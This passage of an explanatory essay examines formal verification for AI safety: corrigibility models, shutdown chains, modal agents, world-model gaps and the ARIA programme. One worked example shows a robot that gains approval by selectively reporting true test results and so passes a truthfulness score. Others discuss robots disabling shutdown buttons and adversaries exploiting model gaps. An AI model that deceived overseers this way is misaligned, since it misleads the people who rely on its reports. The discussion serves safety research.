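A cleverer search doesn't remove the limit. Kang and Kim consider a search that tries possible attacks on a program and reports "no violation found" after a set number of failures. Under mild assumptions, it will report this for infinitely many unsafe programs, even if an excellent AI picks the attacks. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of those exceptions would produce a procedure that correctly sorts every program into safe or unsafe. A theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 rules out such a procedure.

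The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a particular program can still be proved safe. The usual proof finds an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes a violation. A computer can check each of these conditions on single states and single steps, and together they cover runs of any length. An exhaustive search of a finite model also covers long runs, because a run with more steps than the model has states must revisit a state the search has already examined.

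Results from a small model may not hold for a larger one. Suppose a robot builds a chain of helpers, and each machine stops when it receives a shutdown command and passes the command to the next machine one step later. Chains of any length obey a rule that every machine must eventually stop, because the command reaches each machine in turn. If the rule is instead that every machine must stop within five steps of the first command, the sixth helper breaks it. A search of chains with up to four helpers finds no violation of either rule.

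The number in the second rule is a warning. If a definition contains a deadline or a budget larger than the search's limits, the search hasn't reached the point where the behaviour could change. A definition without such a number can still fail beyond those limits, since one repair of Harms's formula worked with two value functions and failed with three. To cover all sizes, the modeller needs an argument like the one for the first rule, or like Lowe's proof that two runs are enough for any attack on his repaired protocol. A larger finite search can't replace that argument. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites a computer check of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which covers every case up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> but not the next even number.

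### Actions nobody put in the model

If a modeller never thinks of an action, it will probably be missing from both the theorem and the program, and the two will agree despite the omission. A partial remedy, which makes the model larger, is to describe the agent by its basic abilities instead of its plans. A modeller who lists "work" and "push" may forget "block", but a robot that can move its arm to any of ten places can reach its button even if nobody thought of that action.

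A search over basic abilities can find combinations that nobody planned for. In *Secure Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) modelled the security of the environment where developers train an AI. They proved six invariants, then exhaustively searched a small implementation up to a fixed bound. The implementation satisfied all six, but the search also found a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act for them. They fixed this by adding a requirement about where a request came from. The search could find the problem because the implementation already included the tool calls involved.

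A modeller can also add a wildcard action that sets any one variable to any value. It will break most theorems, but the variables it changes to do so are the ones engineers have to protect. For the button, these include the state of the wire and the payment for a press. The wildcard can't change variables that the model leaves out.

### Recognising manipulation

A program can detect a lost message by comparing what one computer sent with what the other received. Some engineering failures are harder to define. Brooker and Desai describe "metastable" failures, in which a burst of traffic overloads a system and it stays overloaded after the burst ends, often because its users' programs keep retrying. The usual properties, that nothing bad happens and that something good eventually does, don't describe such failures well. AWS increasingly studies them by simulation.

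Manipulation is even harder. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward whenever the manager approves a trip. Inspectors have tested the brakes and the load, and each test had an even chance of going well. The trip is worth 5 to the manager if both tests went well and −5 otherwise. The robot may report one result, and the manager approves the trip if that result is good.

The robot reports a good result whenever there is one, so the manager approves three trips out of four and loses 1.25 on average. If she had seen both results, she would have approved one in four and gained 1.25 on average. Every message is true, so the robot gets the maximum on Nayebi's truthfulness score. A single bad trip wouldn't prove that the reporting is at fault either, because it could be bad luck.

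The modeller can detect the manipulation by requiring the manager's decision to match the one she would have made with full information. The manipulative robot fails this test in two of the four cases. But an honest robot that always reports the brakes also fails in one case, and a robot that frightens the manager into the right decision passes.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that such substitutes may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once an AI optimises for them. People also disagree about edge cases of "harm". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can easily define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

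Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help write it. For example, an AI could look for cases in which two proposed definitions disagree. Judging one concrete case is easier than judging a definition. The people judging these cases should look at the run itself, not only the AI's verdict. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that operators tend to rely too much on authoritative predictions, even when these are wrong.

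### One author, one misconception

Suppose a researcher takes "off" to mean that the robot's motors have stopped, while the operators also expect its computer to stop. If the researcher writes both the proof and the program using this definition, the program's runs will agree with the theorem and won't reveal the misunderstanding.

A second author helps only if the two make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that if two redundant parts each fail at most once in *n* times, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in *n*<sup>2</sup> times. If two people each misread a requirement 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both misread it 1% of the time. If half of each person's mistakes come from an unclear sentence that misleads everybody, that rises to about 5.3%. It is therefore better for the second person to start from the operators'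 own description than from the first person's theorem.

Another option is to give the second person a different job. In its *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, assigns some teams to build and verify security-critical components and another team to attack them.

### Agents that read each other's code

Simulation can also fail to finish when agents predict each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players are programs that can read each other's source code, and each decides by simulating the other, then the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

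A program can avoid this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself. But such a program will defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. A test against an identical copy would not reveal this.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of simulation. Its agent FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates with itself because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. FairBot's definition makes that conditional provable for the statement "FairBot cooperates with itself". FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it would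 gain by defecting. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because it also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' actions. Nobody has to run the proof searches to find out what such agents do. Two of the paper's six authors wrote a program that calculates the results, and a short version is enough for these four agents:

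```python
def provable(claim, level):
    return all(claim(k) for k in range(level))

def cooperate(opponent, level):
    return True

def defect(opponent, level):
    return False

def fair(opponent, level):
    return provable(lambda k: opponent(fair, k), level)

def prudent(opponent, level):
    return (provable(lambda k: opponent(prudent, k), level) and
            provable(lambda k: k == 0 or not opponent(defect, k), level))

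bots = [cooperate, defect, fair, prudent]
for x in bots:
    print(x.__name__, ["C" if x(y, 6) else "D" for y in bots])
```

The program treats a claim as provable at a level if it is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every claim is vacuously provable there. Each call goes down at least one level, so the program always finishes.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
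|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Calculating six levels is enough here, even though there are infinitely many. As the level rises, a provability test can change only once, from true to false, and if no test changes between one level and the next, none ever changes again.

The program can also test mutants, such as a PrudentBot without the condition `k == 0 or`. That condition represents an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent, which PrudentBot uses in its second proof. Without it, PrudentBot defects against FairBot and against itself. Barasz and colleagues warn that PrudentBot needs the stronger system, which includes this axiom, to cooperate with itself.

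All this describes ideal agents that can search through proofs of any length. Real programs have limited time, and Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for them. The program above doesn't show how long their searches would take, and Barasz and colleagues say such agents are often very inefficient.

An agent may also be part of the world it reasons about, so that other agents can read its program, copy it or destroy it. Soares and Benja Fallenstein designed Botworld at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to study such cases. Botworld is a grid of squares in which robots carry items, inspect each other and build new robots. Each robot's program is an object inside the world. In Botworld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each robot holds an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. Each robot has one time step to carry its item to the other player's square or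 stay put. If both go, each player gets $2, and if both stay, each gets $1.

Soares explains in *Exploring Botworld* that the aim was to find the smallest example in which a theory of agents fails. Soares had no plans to make Botworld more than an explanatory tool. Its robots run on four basic instructions, so even a simple strategy takes some work to write, and a robot that proves theorems about its own world would be a very large program. Botworld makes a difficult situation precise, but someone still has to work out what an ideal agent would do in it.

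### The gap between model and world

Many critics consider this gap the main problem for safety proofs. Quinn Dougherty, after four years of working with proof assistants, argues in *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make* that it does more damage than the one between a specification and its program. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems fit this view, since most came from false assumptions about the outside world.

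In Kang and Kim's logical version of the argument, a safety proof moves the risk to the proof checker, the underlying theory, the definitions and the *schema*, which fixes what each symbol stands for in the world.

In the button example, the schema determines whether "pressed" means that a finger is on the button or that a signal has reached the robot. This is a definition within the formal system, so no proof can show that it is wrong. Somebody has to compare the model with the robot. Many proofs can share a checker, a theory and definitions, but every new system needs its own comparison, and an adversary will look for mistakes in that comparison.

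Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the gap exists and propose studying it. Their "guaranteed safe AI" programme has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. They rank the options for each part. World models, for example, range from a black-box simulator to a model with a proof that it correctly summarises the laws of physics. By their scales, an exhaustive search of the button model combines a strong verifier with a limited specification, and its weak point as evidence about a real robot is the world model.

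In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used Python testing library, objects that relying on a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model is accurate and could spend that time thinking directly about what might go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

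They also argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε = 0.001, this is 97.5% for 25 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula is correct, but ε has to be measured. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports progress on learned models with measurable error. An error rate measured during ordinary operation may still understate the rate for an agent that gains from finding the model's mistakes.

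Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people, whom nobody can model accurately, by listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the AI against each. This works well for the three-action button with a payment of 9. If the human presses with probability *q*, Work is worth 10 − *q*, while Disable and Press are each worth 9. Work is therefore the single best action for every *q* below 1, and the designer doesn't need to know how often people press. The calculation still assumes the penalty for disabling the button.

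Dickson mainly objects that proofs about physical systems don't exist. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only the software's internal design. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate to about 40%. Dickson also argues that proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating the human body, when the best simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

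A reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That seems right, and the narrower guarantee is still useful. But it doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list, so the problem of actions nobody imagined remains.

Large neural networks are another obstacle because they are far too big for current verification tools. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a way around this in a toy case, where software extracted an algorithm for addition from a trained network and rewrote it in Python. A verifier then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that this approach might not work for every skill, because a physicist can write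 down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother.

ARIA's programme on these ideas has since changed direction. Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through such a checking system has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools and applications, starting with cybersecurity. It also plans to check world models while a system runs, raising an alarm when observations don't fit the model.

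The critics are right about guarantees for AI in the open world. Their argument has less force against small models of corrigibility, which are mainly used to find errors in theorems. A program can show that a definition of alignment accepts every agent, even if the program bears little resemblance to a real AI.

### What the models cost

Modelling one small agent takes little work. The three-action button takes 14 lines of Python. Industrial models take more effort, but sometimes not much more, and Rath spent only a couple of weeks with TLA+ at Amazon. Brooker and Desai still consider the steep learning curve and the need for specialised knowledge the main barriers. Universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. AWS spreads the effort across several tasks by using the same specification to check a design, simulate its performance, test the finished program and monitor it in production.

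Full proofs are slower. Quinn Dougherty warns that a proof team may delay the product team until investors press the company to fire the proof team.

Computing time depends on the number of states, which grows exponentially. Suppose that a robot and each of its helpers can be on or off, obedient or not, and aware of a shutdown command or not. That gives 8 states per machine, and 8<sup>*k*+1</sup> for a robot with *k* helpers:

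| Helpers | States | Time at a million states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.004 seconds |
| 9 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 19 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 36,500 years |

If the helpers are interchangeable, the program needs to record only how many are in each state. With 19 helpers, this leaves about 5.3 million states, which take 5 seconds to search. The shortcut fails if it matters which helper built which. No shortcut of this kind makes it possible to search the states of a real computer, since *n* bits of memory allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them.

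AI has made writing formal models much faster. In 2025, Brooker and Desai expected AI assistants to help developers write them soon. By October 2026, Burgelin and colleagues' agents needed only a day to produce a new protocol and its proof. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for its formal tools because general models would probably acquire many of the same skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

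None of these cases measures how much time AI saves in building a model of a corrigible agent. AI probably saves a lot of time on writing the code and less on deciding what to include. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so people will have to examine them more carefully. In Zhang and colleagues' Lean project, people had to find the false statements themselves.
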